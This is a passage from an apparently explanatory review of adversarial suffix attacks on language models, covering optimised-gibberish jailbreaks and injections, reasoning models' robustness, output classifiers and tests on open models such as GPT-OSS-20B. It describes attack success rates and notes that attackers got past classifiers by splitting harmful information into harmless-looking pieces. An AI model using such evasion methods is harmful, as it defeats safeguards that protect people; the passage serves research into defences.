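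The warning made the attack much harder on a model trained heavily on attacked images, raising the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. It didn't help a model with no such training, and the attack succeeded. If text works the same way, reasoning would protect a model less against gibberish than against readable attacks unless its training had covered similar strings. Gaps in training coverage would then affect the model's reasoning as well as its refusals. McDonald and colleagues didn't test text suffixes, so this is a prediction.

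Hofer and colleagues used optimised gibberish to compare two versions of Qwen3-235B, an ordinary one and one that reasons at length. With tokens optimised for many tasks, the reasoning version followed the injected instruction in 22.3% of runs and the ordinary version in 29.6%. With tokens optimised for one task, the rates were 21.7% and 24.4%. Reasoning seems to have helped a little, though the two versions also differ in their training.

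### Filters around the model

Companies now combine refusal training with separate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the system and later checks for misuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first check that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic says this system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the system uses less computation and refuses fewer requests than the previous version.

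A classifier that reads the reply can catch a harmful answer even if it can't interpret the gibberish that produced it. Anthropic found that attackers could still get past its classifiers by splitting harmful information into pieces that looked harmless. This weakness is different from poor generalisation to strange text.

These safeguards make failed attacks hard to interpret. Suppose a suffix makes a model write harmful answers to 40% of requests, and a classifier blocks 95% of those answers. The user sees a success rate of 2%, the same as if the model had complied with only 2% of requests and had no classifier. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* attributes the low rates on commercial models mainly to such filters, but its results can't separate a filter's effect from the model's.

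A successful attack is more informative than a failed one because the model must have written the harmful answer, whatever filters the company uses. The 2023 results therefore show that several commercial models could fail to refuse when given gibberish made for other models, but not that they failed because the text was unnatural.

OpenAI has published one figure that seems to reflect the model more than its filters. GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes Astra's greater robustness to new training techniques. The 91.5% covers the whole set of tests, so it doesn't show how Astra responds to optimised gibberish. There seems to be no public test of adversarial suffixes on a leading commercial model with its filters switched off.

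Testing open models from the same companies can partly substitute for testing their leading models without filters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) ran GCG on several open models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can run without OpenAI's filters. The attack used GPT-OSS-20B's weights and got harmful answers from it to both general and coding requests. Larger models were harder to break, and judging success by an answer's opening words made the attack look much more effective than it was. GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than OpenAI's leading models and may have had different safety tuning, so the result may not apply to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run the same search on their own leading models with the filters off.
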